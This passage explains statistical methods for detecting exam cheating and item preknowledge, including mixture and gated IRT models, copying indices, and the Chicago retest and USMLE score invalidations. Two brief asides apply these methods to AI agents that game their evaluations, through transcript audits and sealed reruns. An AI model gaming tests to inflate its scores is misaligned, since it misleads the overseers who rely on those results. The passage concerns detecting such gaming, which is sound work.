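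If the exam body knows which items leaked, it can remove them and estimate ability from the rest. The estimate is unbiased if the remaining items are secure and measure the same ability, but it is less precise because the test is shorter. Removing items because a student passed them unexpectedly biases an honest student's estimate downward, since honest students sometimes pass hard items and this deletes only those passes while keeping the fails.

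Robust estimation keeps all the items but gives some of them less weight. In the Rasch model, it solves

Σ ω(rᵢ)(xᵢ − pᵢ) = 0, where rᵢ = θ − bᵢ

The distance rᵢ is the gap between the student's ability and the item's difficulty, and ω is the weight. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives every item a weight of 1. Robert Mislevy and Darrell Bock proposed biweight estimation in 1982. Its weight is (1 − r²/B²)² up to a chosen distance B and zero beyond it, so an item far above or below the student's level has no influence. *Robust Estimation of Latent Ability in Item Response Models* (Christof Schuster and Ke-Hai Yuan, 2011) studied a gentler alternative named after the statistician Peter Huber. Its weight stays at 1 up to a distance H and then falls as H/|r|, without reaching zero.

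Suppose a test has ten items at each of six difficulties, b = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. A student with a true ability of 0 passes 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 of the items in the first five groups, as expected. The ten hardest items have leaked, and the student passes nine of them, when we would expect none or one.

| Method | Estimated ability (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, all items | 0.94 |
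| Huber weights, H = 1 | 0.48 |
| Biweight, B = 4 | 0.39 |
| Maximum likelihood, leaked items removed | 0.00 |

The robust methods remove about half the bias or a little more. They cannot remove all of it because the leaked items still have some weight and their errors all go in the same direction. A smaller B would further reduce the influence of these items but would also discard more honest answers and make the estimate less precise.

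Robust weights help most when the leaked items' difficulty is far from the student's level. If the ten items at b = 0 had leaked instead, they would keep almost their full weight, and robust estimation would barely correct the score. The weights also cannot distinguish leaked answers from real expertise. If the student had earned the nine passes on the hardest items honestly, the biweight estimate would still fall from 0.94 to 0.39.

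Recalculating lz* with robust estimates can also produce too many false alarms. Gorney and colleagues cite earlier work by Sinharay in which this happened with both kinds of weights, and suggest that their tail corrections may help.

In the example, only removing the leaked items recovered the student's true ability, and that required knowing which items had leaked. A person-fit index gives one number for the whole pattern, so it cannot identify the leaked items. Models with a separate class for cheating are designed to jointly estimate which answers were dishonest and how able the student is.

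## Mixture models that separate cheating from ability

A mixture model treats each response as coming from one of several hidden classes, here honest and gamed, and estimates the probability of each.

### Evidence from one response

Suppose examinees game 20% of their responses, and a gamed response passes 95% of the time. If an honest examinee would pass the item with probability p, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a pass was gamed:

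P(gamed | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8p)

| Honest chance of passing (p) | Probability of gaming after a pass | Probability of gaming after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (hard item) | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 (easy item) | 0.21 | 0.11 |

A pass on the easy item hardly changes the initial 20% probability of gaming, because honest examinees usually pass it too. A pass on the hard item is 9.5 times as likely with gaming as without it (0.95/0.1), so it raises the probability to 70%.

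If an examinee has seen either all the leaked items or none, the evidence accumulates across passes. The odds of cheating start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each pass multiplies them by 0.95/p. Three passes on hard leaked items raise the odds to 214 and the probability of cheating to 99.5%, whereas three passes on easy ones raise the probability to only 23%. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* calls models that classify the whole examinee "person class" models. A "response class" model lets an examinee behave differently from item to item and estimates a separate probability for each response.

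The same calculation can correct a score without deciding whether any single pass was gamed. If the decision to game was independent of whether an honest attempt would have succeeded, the counterfactual pass rate q for a gamed pass equals p. The pass on the hard item then counts as 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.37 of an honest pass, and the pass on the easy item counts as 0.98.

The example took p as known, but in a real test p depends on the examinee's ability, and cheating inflates the estimate of that ability. The full models therefore estimate ability and cheating together from the same answers.

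### Segall's model of test compromise

Some exams run continuously and reuse their questions, so early test-takers can pass them on to later ones. Segall (2002), in *An Item Response Model for Characterizing Test Compromise*, modelled a response in such an exam as

P(pass) = k + (1 − k) × P_honest

P_honest is an IRT curve with a third parameter for lucky guesses. The hidden variable k is 1 if the examinee has previewed the item and 0 if not. The analyst fixes k at 0 for secure items. For exposed items, a second IRT curve gives the chance that k = 1, based on the examinee's tendency to preview items and two item parameters.

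Segall fitted the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of sets of parameter values, with more probable sets appearing more often. Summaries of the draws show how many items examinees had previewed and how many marks they gained as a result. In Segall's simulations, these summaries were useful when a small sample of examinees took at least some items known to be secure.

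This model assumes that examinees always pass items they have previewed, so failing an item proves that the examinee had not seen it. Shu (2010), in *Detecting Test Cheating Using a Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model*, objects that cheaters are unlikely to remember every answer, and warns that the model loses power to detect them when this assumption is wrong.

### Updating suspicion after each answer

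McLeod, Lewis and Thissen (2003), in *A Bayesian method for the detection of item preknowledge*, worked on adaptive tests, which choose each question according to the examinee's earlier answers. Their hidden variable is whether the examinee is using preknowledge at all. According to *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, the method starts from a prior probability of preknowledge and updates it after every response. The honest curve is

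P(pass) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where c is the chance of a lucky guess. Under preknowledge, a larger value c′ replaces c. If an examinee has memorised an item with probability m and always passes the items they have memorised, then c′ = c + m(1 − c), which is Segall's response function averaged over k. McLeod and colleagues made the chance of memorising an item depend on its difficulty.

Suppose c is 0.2 and m is 0.5, so c′ is 0.6. On a hard item where σ is 0.1, the chance of passing is 0.28 without preknowledge and 0.64 with it, so a pass multiplies the odds of preknowledge by 2.3. On an easy item where σ is 0.9, the chances are 0.92 and 0.96, so a pass barely changes the odds. The final index is the logarithm of the accumulated odds.

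On a 28-item test with 15 compromised items, the method caught 80% of cheaters and wrongly flagged 3% of honest examinees. If 5% of 1,000 examinees cheated, it would flag about 40 cheaters and 29 honest people.

### The deterministic, gated model

Shu, Henson and Luecht (2013), in *Using Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model to Detect Test Cheating*, gave every examinee two abilities. True ability, θ_t, describes what the examinee knows, and cheating ability, θ_c, describes how well they do with leaked answers. The chance of a pass is

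- σ(θ_c − b) if the examinee is a cheater and the item has leaked
- σ(θ_t − b) in every other case

The hidden variable T is 1 for cheaters and 0 for everyone else, and is the "gate" that selects between the two abilities. A cheater's chance of passing still depends on the item's difficulty, and the model doesn't assume that cheaters remember every answer. The analyst must specify beforehand which items have leaked.

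The model is fitted by MCMC, and T is 1 in every draw where θ_c is higher than θ_t. The share of such draws is the index of cheating, but it is not the probability that the examinee cheated. An honest examinee's index should be about 0.5, because the two abilities have the same prior and the answers provide no evidence that either is higher. Shu therefore flagged only examinees whose index was above 0.9.

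The model estimates true ability from only the secure items in draws where T is 1, and from all the items where T is 0. Suppose an examinee's estimated ability is 1.0 based on all the items but 0 based on the secure ones, and T is 1 in 70% of the draws. The average estimate is then roughly 0.3. For examinees who seem honest, this method keeps most of the information from the leaked items, which would be lost if the analyst removed those items for everybody.

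### Tests of the gated model

Shu simulated exams with 2,000 examinees and varied test length, the share of leaked items, the number of cheaters and how much they gained. The table gives averages for exams in which half the items had leaked and cheaters gained about two standard deviations of ability. The ability error is the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true ability, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

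| Examinees who cheat | Cheaters caught, 40 items | Cheaters caught, 80 items | Ability error, 40 items | Ability error, 80 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 91% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 64% | 87% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 35% | 70% | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The model wrongly flagged between 0.05% and 5.5% of honest examinees in these exams. It caught a much smaller share of the cheaters who gained little. When 5% of examinees cheated and their average gain was 0.7, it found 24% of the cheaters on the 40-item test and 39% on the 80-item test. Shu considers this acceptable because small gains distort the scores only slightly. The ability errors are averages over all examinees, so when 5% cheat, the errors mostly show how well the model measures honest people.

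Detection fell as cheating spread, as it also does for person-fit indices. The model attributes part of the cheaters' gain to the leaked items being easy, and its ability scale drifts. The simpler index lz caught almost no cheaters on the 40-item tests when 70% of examinees cheated. Shu also tried a t-test that compared each examinee's ability on leaked and secure items. It caught more cheaters than the gated model, but on 40-item tests with 5% cheating it also flagged about 40% of honest examinees.

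Smaller exams produced many more false alarms. Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy*, applied the gated model to medical exams at the University of Porto. They first simulated exams like the real ones, with 200 students and 100 items, 20 of them reused from earlier exams. With large gains from cheating and the same cut-off of 0.9, the results were:

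| Students who cheat | Cheaters caught | Honest students flagged | Flagged students who had cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 22% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 34% |
| 35% | 84% | 6% | 88% |
| 70% | 91% | 2% | 99% |

The prior may be one reason for the false alarms. Severo and colleagues gave cheating ability a higher average than true ability, so the index starts well above 0.5 before the student has answered anything. Answers to only 20 reused items may not be enough to outweigh the prior. The 80 new items help keep the ability scale fixed, which may be why detection did not fall as cheating spread.

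On six real exams, the model flagged at most 3.4% of students. Severo and colleagues corrected these figures for the model's error rates, using the same relationship as the Rogan–Gladen correction, and estimated that between 1.2% and 3.7% of students had preknowledge. But these estimates depend heavily on simulated error rates that do not fit the real exams. In the simulation with 5% cheating, the model wrongly flagged 22% of honest students. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 40 students in an exam with 200 honest ones.

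### Adding response times

A student who already knows an answer can often give it quickly, so response times can help to separate cheating from ability. Wang and Xu (2015), in *A mixture hierarchical model for response times and response accuracy*, developed a model of this kind for rapid guessing rather than preknowledge. Each response has a hidden indicator η, which is 1 for a rapid guess and 0 if the examinee tried to solve the item. *Bayesian Analysis of Aberrant Response and Response Time Data* gives the response function in this form:

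P(pass) = (1 − η) × P_solving + η × g

P_solving follows an ordinary IRT curve, and g is the chance that a rapid guess at that item is right. The response-time model has the same two parts. When an examinee is solving an item, the expected logarithm of the time depends on how long the item usually takes and how fast that examinee works. *A heteroscedastic hidden Markov mixture model for responses and categorized response times* explains that rapid guesses share one distribution of times across all items and examinees. Wang and Xu warn that ignoring the mixture will bias estimates of ability and difficulty.

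Time alone cannot distinguish a rapid guess from a remembered answer, since both are fast, but remembered answers are right more often. If a guess passes 25% of the time and a remembered answer 95% of the time, a fast pass is 3.8 times as likely with preknowledge as with guessing, and a fast fail is 15 times as likely with guessing as with preknowledge.

Because each response has its own indicator, the model can represent an examinee who guesses on some items and solves others. This helps when a test contains several kinds of misbehaviour, but an analyst has to combine the indicators afterwards to identify cheaters or leaked items.

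### When nobody knows which items leaked

Exam bodies often suspect a leak without knowing which items it included. Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection*, estimate the cheaters and the leaked items together. Their response function is

P(pass) = σ(θ − b + ξηδ)

Here the hidden variables are ξ, which is 1 for a cheater, and η, which is 1 for a leaked item. In Wang and Xu's model, η has a different meaning. The advantage δ applies only when a cheater answers a leaked item, and it is the same for every such pair. In the version with response times, cheaters also answer leaked items faster.

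This is possible because cheaters do unexpectedly well on the same items. One examinee may pass a few hard items by luck, but if 40 examinees all do better than expected on the same 60 items, they probably have something in common. Chen and colleagues fit the model with parallel tempering, an MCMC method that runs several chains at once. Some chains sample from a flattened version of the probability distribution, and the chains can swap positions, which keeps the sampler from getting stuck on one division of people and items.

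The model was tested on a licensing exam with 170 items and 1,624 test-takers. The testing programme had flagged 41 people as likely cheaters and 64 items as compromised, but the model did not use these labels. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Evidence used | Finding cheaters | Finding compromised items |
|---|---|---|
| Total score or share of correct answers | 0.552 | 0.524 |
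| Average response time | 0.717 | 0.606 |
| Model with answers only | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Model with answers and times | 0.892 | 0.867 |

The model estimated from the answers alone that 2.8% of test-takers had cheated and 40% of the items had leaked. The programme's labels put these figures at 2.5% and 38%. The labels came from an investigation that may have missed some cheaters, so the comparisons are not exact.

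The estimated advantage was much smaller than in the opening example. A δ of 0.895 multiplies a cheater's odds of passing a leaked item by 2.4, which raises the chance from 10% to 21% on a hard item and from 50% to 71% on a medium one. If 2.8% of people cheat, one pass on that hard item raises the probability of cheating only to 5.8%. Medium items are better for detecting cheating here because a cheater still fails most of the hard ones. Which items give the most evidence therefore depends on how much cheating helps.

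Chen and colleagues rank people by their probability of cheating and flag from the top as long as the average probability of innocence among those flagged stays within a chosen limit. With cheating probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70 and a limit of 5%, they would flag only the first three people, because adding the fourth would raise the average probability of innocence from 4.7% to 11%. On the licensing exam, the answers-only model flagged 25 people at a limit of 1%, 46 at 5% and 61 at 10%.

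The rule worked well in simulations where the model was correct. With 2,000 examinees, 200 items and 10% cheating, the answers-only model had a median area under the curve of 0.981. At a limit of 5%, a median of 4.8% of the flagged examinees were innocent. With 50 items, the median area was still 0.955.

### When a cheater looks like an abler examinee

A model is identified if different parameter values always predict different data. Otherwise, even an unlimited number of answers can't determine which values are right. Shu began with a more general gated model, in which each examinee had a degree of cheating and each item a degree of exposure, and found that it was not identified. Shu tried to solve this by reducing both to yes or no and supplying the list of leaked items.

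Suppose every item in a test has leaked and has a difficulty of 0. An honest examinee with an ability of 1.39 passes 80% of the items. So does a cheater with an ability of 0 and an advantage of 1.39, because only the sum of ability and advantage enters the formula. Both explanations give every possible set of answers the same probability, however long the test is.

Secure items help distinguish cheating from ability. Suppose an examinee passes 16 of 20 leaked items and 10 of 20 secure ones, all equally difficult. Without cheating, the best-fitting explanation is a 65% pass rate on all items. Separate rates of 80% on leaked items and 50% on secure ones make these results 7.6 times as likely as the single rate does. With twice as many items and the same pass rates, they would be 58 times as likely. These ratios somewhat overstate the evidence for cheating, because two fitted rates always explain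 the results at least as well as one.

The analyst also has to know which items are secure. Suppose a test has two sets of items, A and B, with these pass rates:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the class | 50% | 50% |
| One examinee | 80% | 50% |

Two explanations predict the same pass rates in all four cells. The obvious one is that everyone has an ability of 0, all the items have a difficulty of 0, and the examinee had seen set A, which gave an advantage of 1.39. The other is that the examinee is honest and abler than the rest of the class, who had all seen set B. In that case the examinee's ability is 0, the others' is −1.39 and the difficulty of set A is −1.39. The others pass half of set A because the items are easy enough to offset their low ability, and half of set B because they had seen it.

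The model of Chen and colleagues has this same form, so the answers alone cannot rule out the second explanation. Its prior doesn't help, because under it a 3% share of cheaters is as plausible as a 97% share. The model favours the first explanation because it assumes that cheating is unrelated to ability and that leaks are unrelated to difficulty, whereas in the second explanation all the cheaters are weaker than the honest examinee and the leaked items are harder than the secure ones. An exam body that knows even a few items in set B are secure can reject the second explanation without these assumptions.

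A strong prior can produce an answer where the data cannot, but the answer then depends on the prior. In the earlier example of a test on which every item has leaked, suppose that 5% of examinees cheat and that cheating always gives an advantage of 1.39. If honest abilities have a standard deviation of 1, an ability of 1.39 is fairly unusual, and a person who performs at that level on a long test has a 12% probability of having cheated. If the standard deviation is 2, the same answers give a probability of 6%.

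Extra data are safer to use if cheating affects them in a way that ability does not. Response times meet this condition only partly, because able examinees also tend to work faster (in the licensing exam, ability and speed had a correlation of 0.41). The timing model therefore compares an examinee's speed on leaked items with their speed on the others. *Faking in high-stakes personality assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) also uses response times to help separate honest from faked answers to personality questions. In a mixture model for agent attempts, the transcript audit can take the place of response times.

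### Mislabelled classes and wrong curves

Even when the data clearly contain two classes, the analyst has to decide what the classes mean, because special knowledge of a topic can look like preknowledge. In the model of Chen and colleagues, any departure from the ordinary IRT curve counts as preknowledge. They suggest checking that curve on earlier exams without leaks and using the model's results only to choose cases for further investigation.

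The Porto exams show how hard it can be to tell what a class represents. Pass rates on reused items rose by 3.5 percentage points at the first reuse and 6.9 at the second. Some students may have obtained the questions improperly, but others may have studied old exams, and the gated model would treat the resulting gains alike. A model of rapid guessing can also mislabel a class. If most of the fast answers to an item come from people who already knew it, the estimated chance g that a "guess" is right will be high, and the "guessing" class will consist mostly of cheaters.

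Errors in the list of leaked items also distort the estimates. Suppose a cheater would honestly pass 50% of a set of equally difficult items but passes 95% of the leaked ones. If 5 of 20 items labelled secure have leaked, the cheater will pass about 61% of that set, and the model will overestimate their ability by 0.46 logits. The gap between the leaked and secure sets also shrinks, which makes the cheating harder to detect. *Advancing test security* reports that detection becomes significantly worse when analysts misidentify leaked items, and proposes a gated model that uses response times and identifies the leaked items itself.

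If a model's curve for honest answers has the wrong shape, it can create false evidence of cheating. The gated model has no parameter for lucky guesses. Suppose it gives a weak student a 5% chance of answering a hard four-option question correctly. If the student knows the answer 5% of the time and otherwise guesses, the real chance is about 29%. With the figures from the opening example, the model would calculate a 0.83 probability that a pass was gamed, when the correct value is 0.45. A weak student who guesses well on several leaked items could therefore look like a cheater.

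Standard measures of fit, such as BIC and AIC, can favour different curves. Severo and colleagues compared an IRT model that gives all items the same discrimination, as the gated model does, with one that lets discrimination vary. BIC favoured equal discrimination in all eight exams they examined, while AIC favoured varying discrimination in five.

Chen and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by simulating data that broke their model's assumptions, again with 2,000 examinees and 200 items:

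| Departure from the model | Median area under the curve | Median share of innocent people among those flagged, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 1.2% |
| Items differ in discrimination | 0.965 | 1.5% |
| Weaker examinees cheat more | 0.927 | 2.3% |
| The advantage varies | 0.975 | 2.6% |

The model still ranked examinees well, but at the strictest limit it made up to about twice as many false accusations as when the data fit its assumptions. At limits of 5% and 10%, the median share of innocent people accused stayed within the limit. The departures from the model's assumptions were fairly mild. The most discriminating items were at most 1.5 times as discriminating as the least, and none of the simulations included lucky guessing or a group of honest examinees with special knowledge of some items.

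## How exam bodies detect cheating and decide whether a score stands

Investigators look for the traces that specific kinds of cheating leave, because an exam body has to decide what to do about a particular person's score, and a general index of suspicion doesn't show what that person did. A candidate who copies from a neighbour will share the neighbour's mistakes, while one who has seen leaked questions will do better on those than on the rest of the exam.

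### Copied answers

Identical wrong answers are stronger evidence of copying than identical right answers, because two able candidates will often both be right, and a four-option question has three wrong options. The K-index counts how many of the source's wrong answers a suspected copier also gave. It compares that count with the number of matches expected from candidates who got as many questions wrong as the suspect. Suppose the source has 10 wrong answers and such candidates typically share 20% of them. The binomial probability of sharing eight or more is then about 1 in 13,000.

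Omega, which James Wollack introduced in 1997, uses all the matching answers, right and wrong. An IRT model for multiple-choice questions first gives the chance Pᵢ that the suspect, working alone, would pick the same option as the source on item i. If M is the actual number of matches, then

ω = (M − Σ Pᵢ) / √[Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)]

The sum in the numerator is the expected number of matches, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of matches. The table gives an example for a 40-item exam.

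| Source's answer | Items | Chance of a match | Expected matches | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 24 |
| Wrong | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | | 20 | 32 |

The variance is 30 × 0.24 + 10 × 0.16 = 8.8, so the standard deviation is 2.97 and ω is 12/2.97, or 4.05. In a standard normal distribution, the probability of a value at least this high is about 1 in 38,000. The generalized binomial test, published by Wim van der Linden and Leonardo Sotaridona in 2006, uses the same chances Pᵢ but calculates the exact probability of at least 32 matches, which is about 1 in 36,000.

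The strength of this evidence depends on how many pairs the analyst compared. In an exam with 1,644 candidates, each of whom could have copied from any other, there are 2.7 million pairs of copier and source. If each pair had a 1 in 36,000 chance of a false alarm, about 75 innocent pairs would be flagged. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm to 5% would take a threshold of about 1 in 54 million. A seating plan can greatly reduce the number of pairs to compare. In a room of 30 where each candidate can see four others, there are only 120 pairs, and the expected number of false alarms at the 1 in 36,000 rate is 0.003.

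Copying is also somewhat harder to detect because the copied answers raise the suspect's estimated ability, and with it the expected number of matches. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, an economic study of cheating by teachers, note that most methods of this kind catch only the most blatant copying. A high ω also doesn't show how the answers came to match. Two candidates who bought the same faulty answer key will share its mistakes even if they sat the exam in different cities.

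### Leaked questions

If an exam body knows which questions leaked, it can compare a candidate's performance on those questions with their performance on the secure ones. In 2017 Sandip Sinharay proposed two tests for this comparison, a likelihood-ratio test and a score test.

Suppose a candidate passes 12 of 20 exposed items and 24 of 40 secure ones, or 60% of each. The equal rates can still be a sign of cheating, because the exposed items are harder (difficulty 1, against 0 for the secure items). In the Rasch model, a 60% pass rate implies an ability of 0.41 on the secure items and 1.41 on the exposed ones. The single ability that best explains all 36 passes is 0.76.

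| Items | Number | Difficulty | Passes | Passes expected at an ability of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 20 | 1 | 12 | 8.8 |
| Secure | 40 | 0 | 24 | 27.2 |

The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better two abilities explain a candidate's answers than one does. Here the answers are 5.0 times as likely with two. Doubling the natural logarithm of that ratio gives 3.2, whose square root is 1.8. The analyst makes the result positive if the candidate did better than expected on the exposed items and negative if they did worse. For honest candidates, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so about 3.6% of them would get 1.8 or higher.

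The score test needs only the single ability estimate. It divides the surplus of passes on the exposed items by its standard deviation:

(12 − 8.8) / √[I_E × I_S / (I_E + I_S)]

I_E is the sum of p(1 − p) over the exposed items, where p is the expected chance of passing an item, and I_S is the same sum over the secure items. With I_E = 4.9 and I_S = 8.7, the result is again 1.8.

A cut-off at this level would flag 36 of every 1,000 honest candidates, so the result is too weak to act on. A candidate who passed 19 of the exposed items and only 16 of the secure ones would score 6.1 on the likelihood-ratio test. The normal approximation puts the probability of an honest candidate scoring that high at less than 1 in 2 billion, although it is not reliable so far into the tail. The test can therefore detect extensive preknowledge, but it may miss a candidate who remembers a few leaked answers. The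 test also needs item difficulties estimated before the leak, because afterwards the exposed items look easier than they are.

For their *Handbook of Quantitative Methods for Detecting Cheating on Tests* (2017), Gregory Cizek and James Wollack provided shared data sets so that researchers could compare methods. One came from the licensing exam on which researchers tested lz* and the model of Chen and colleagues. Those two results are hard to compare, because the result for lz* is the share of likely cheats it caught, while the result for the model measures how well it ranks candidates. The testing programme had also identified the likely cheats partly by statistical analysis, so a method that resembles its analysis will look more accurate than it is.

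### Response times and erasures

Computer-based exams record how long each answer took. Suppose a question takes the average candidate 80 seconds. A candidate who usually takes a quarter less time than average should need 60 seconds, but answers in 15. If the logarithm of the time normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, this answer is 2.8 standard deviations too fast. One fast answer proves little, but if the candidate took 39% less time than expected on average over 20 leaked questions, the shortfall would be about 4.5 standard errors. If the candidate's answers are fast and correct only on the leaked questions, general quickness can't easily explain the pattern, though recent study of those topics might.

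On paper exams, investigators look for erasures, especially changes from wrong to right answers. Suppose students in a district average one such change, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A class of 25 that averages three is 6.7 standard errors above the district average. That calculation assumes students change their answers independently, but a teacher can raise the whole class's count without cheating by telling students to check their work.

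At Stratfield, an award-winning elementary school in Connecticut, the company that scored the 1996 exam found up to five times as many erasures as at other schools in the district, and 89% of them changed a wrong answer to a right one. Scores fell significantly when the students retook the test. Jacob and Levitt also describe a 1980s investigation in Chicago of 23 schools that were suspected because of erasures, odd score increases, large orders of blank answer sheets and tip-offs. On a controlled retest, these schools did much worse than 17 comparison schools.

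### Two signals in Chicago classrooms

Jacob and Levitt looked for classes in Chicago's public schools where a teacher or administrator had cheated on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. They had each student's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, for more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately. They couldn't examine erasures because they had no access to the original answer sheets. Their method combined two signals.

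One signal was a large rise in scores that did not last. Cheating raises a class's scores in one year, but the students have learned nothing extra and usually fall back in the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

If a class's gain is at the 98th percentile one year and the same students' gain is at the 5th percentile the next, the class scores 1.86 out of a possible 2. If the students' next gain is instead at the 60th percentile, as might happen after a year with an excellent teacher, the score is 1.12.

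The other signal was suspicious answers, which combined four measures:

- the least likely block of identical answers on consecutive questions
- the overall correlation between students' answers
- how much that correlation varied from question to question
- how often students missed easy questions but got hard ones right

A class can show suspicious answer patterns or a large, temporary score gain without any cheating. For example, it may do well on certain questions because its teacher spent months on that topic. In ordinary classes the two signals were only weakly related, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, the chance of a large, temporary gain rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt estimated how many of these classes would have had such gains if the weak relationship had still held, and attributed the excess to cheating.

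If the signals were unrelated, only 0.25% of classes would be in the top 5% on both. The estimated excess at that cut-off was 1.1% of classes on any one test, which suggests that roughly four in five of the classes above both cut-offs had cheated. With other cut-offs, the estimate was as high as 2.1%. Between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one of the four tests in a year.

The estimate depends on assuming that the weak relationship would have continued among honest classes with very unusual answers. When Jacob and Levitt randomly assigned real students to imaginary classes, the method found no cheating, so the calculation does not create the excess. They also simulated cheating by correcting answers in real data. The method detected it only 4% of the time when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and less than 60% of the time when they corrected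 six answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged a good teacher who honestly raised scores by as much as the six-answer cheating only 2% of the time. The method therefore probably missed more cheating than it falsely reported.

Cheating also followed incentives. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national reading norms. In a class one standard deviation below average, the policy raised the probability of cheating on a test by about 0.43 percentage points, compared with an overall base rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average, where probation was little threat, showed no significant change.

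### The retest

In spring 2002 the school system let the economists Jacob and Levitt choose classes for a retest under controlled conditions. The following year's scores did not exist yet, so they chose classes based on the gain since 2001 and suspicious answers. Specially trained staff gave the retest three to four weeks after the original, used a different version of the exam, and closely guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results for 117 classes.

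The table gives the results in standard score units. A typical student gains about 15 units a year.

| Classes | Number | Reading gain since 2001 | Change on reading retest | Maths gain since 2001 | Change on maths retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
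| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – | – |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | – | – |

A retest is stronger evidence than a flag. A flag means only that honest work would rarely produce such a result, so other unusual explanations remain possible. A retest measures how the students do when nobody can change their answers, so it can prove the suspicion wrong. It also shows roughly how much the original scores were inflated. A sealed rerun can test a suspicion about an agent and estimate the inflation in the same way.

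Scores can also fall on a retest for innocent reasons, though. Students may not try as hard, and these students knew the result would not affect them. Unusually high scores also tend to be followed by lower ones because they are partly luck. But randomly chosen comparison classes lost only 2.3 points, so lack of effort can't account for a fall of 16.2. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept their reading gains, so luck is not a good explanation either. None of those classes fell more than seven points in reading, while more than 80% of the most suspicious classes did.

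In maths, the most suspicious classes still showed a gain of 19.3 points after the retest, compared with 16.9 for the whole school system on the original exam. Some of their progress was evidently real, so cancelling the whole gain would have overcorrected their scores. Jacob and Levitt had selected these classes partly for their large gains, so any classes flagged wrongly were more likely to have truly improved.

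The researchers also used the retest to check which signs of cheating best predicted a loss. Among the four answer measures, the strongest was missing easy questions while getting hard ones right, a pattern that person-fit indices are also designed to detect. Classes in the top 1% on this measure lost 9.6 points more than others with similar values on the remaining measures. For identical blocks of answers, the figure was only 3.0 points, although such blocks look more suspicious. The sample was chosen to contain many suspected cheats, so the same weights may not work as well across all classes.

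Retesting one person is less decisive than retesting a class. If a score has a standard error of five points, the difference between two sittings has a standard error of about seven, and an honest candidate will drop by ten points or more about 8% of the time. Averaging over a class removes much of this noise.

The school system used erasure analysis and school visits to investigate 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a grade level on average. It later began disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which Chicago had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam.

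### Invalidated medical licensing scores

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is a series of exams that doctors must pass to practise in the US. On 31 January 2024, the USMLE programme announced that it had found "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal". It said highly irregular patterns can indicate prior access to secure exam content, and it was invalidating the scores in question. According to MDedge, the decision affected 832 medical graduates.

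USMLE (2024) stated that every flagged candidate had irregularities expected in fewer than 1 in 100 million cases under normal testing conditions. At that threshold, a million honest results should produce an average of 0.01 false alarms, if the statistical model is right about such extreme cases. The figure is the chance of such data under normal testing conditions, not the chance that a flagged candidate is innocent. It also doesn't show how the irregularity arose. For example, a candidate might have studied leaked questions in a revision course without knowing they were real.

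USMLE's (2024) rules for questioning passing results require a "good faith basis" for doubting that a result is a valid measure of competence. The rules state that questioning a score does not necessarily imply that the candidate misbehaved or knew of any misbehaviour. A separate procedure deals with accusations of misconduct.

Each candidate had 15 days to ask for a free retest or explain in writing why the score should stand. A staff committee reviewed the explanations. Candidates could appeal its decision to a second committee, which would overturn it only if it was clearly contrary to the weight of the evidence. Candidates could not appear before either committee in person. Those who lost could still take the retest.

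Many Nepali doctors objected to the announcement. The America Nepal Medical Foundation (ANMF, 2024) agreed that those who had cheated should be held accountable but protested that the announcement implicated a whole country. The Hospitalist reports that more than 2,700 people signed a petition asking the programme to change the wording. Searching for cheating mainly in one country may also cause investigators to miss similar cheating elsewhere, even if every flag they raise is correct.

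One of the affected doctors, Latika Giri, sued the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam, alleging discrimination. The court suspended the deadline for candidates to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Discrimination’: Nepal doctors outraged after US licensing exam invalidates their scores*. But on 23 February, Judge Christopher Cooper refused to restore the scores while the case continued. He gave most weight to public safety and the risk of admitting doctors who lacked the knowledge their scores implied, MDedge reports.

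Cooper dismissed the suit in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) gives two reasons. Giri and a second plaintiff had waived their claims by signing release forms, and in any case they had not stated a valid discrimination claim. Neither reason depends on whether the statistical evidence was sound, so the dismissal doesn't show that each flagged candidate had seen leaked questions.

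### Why the score is withheld instead of corrected

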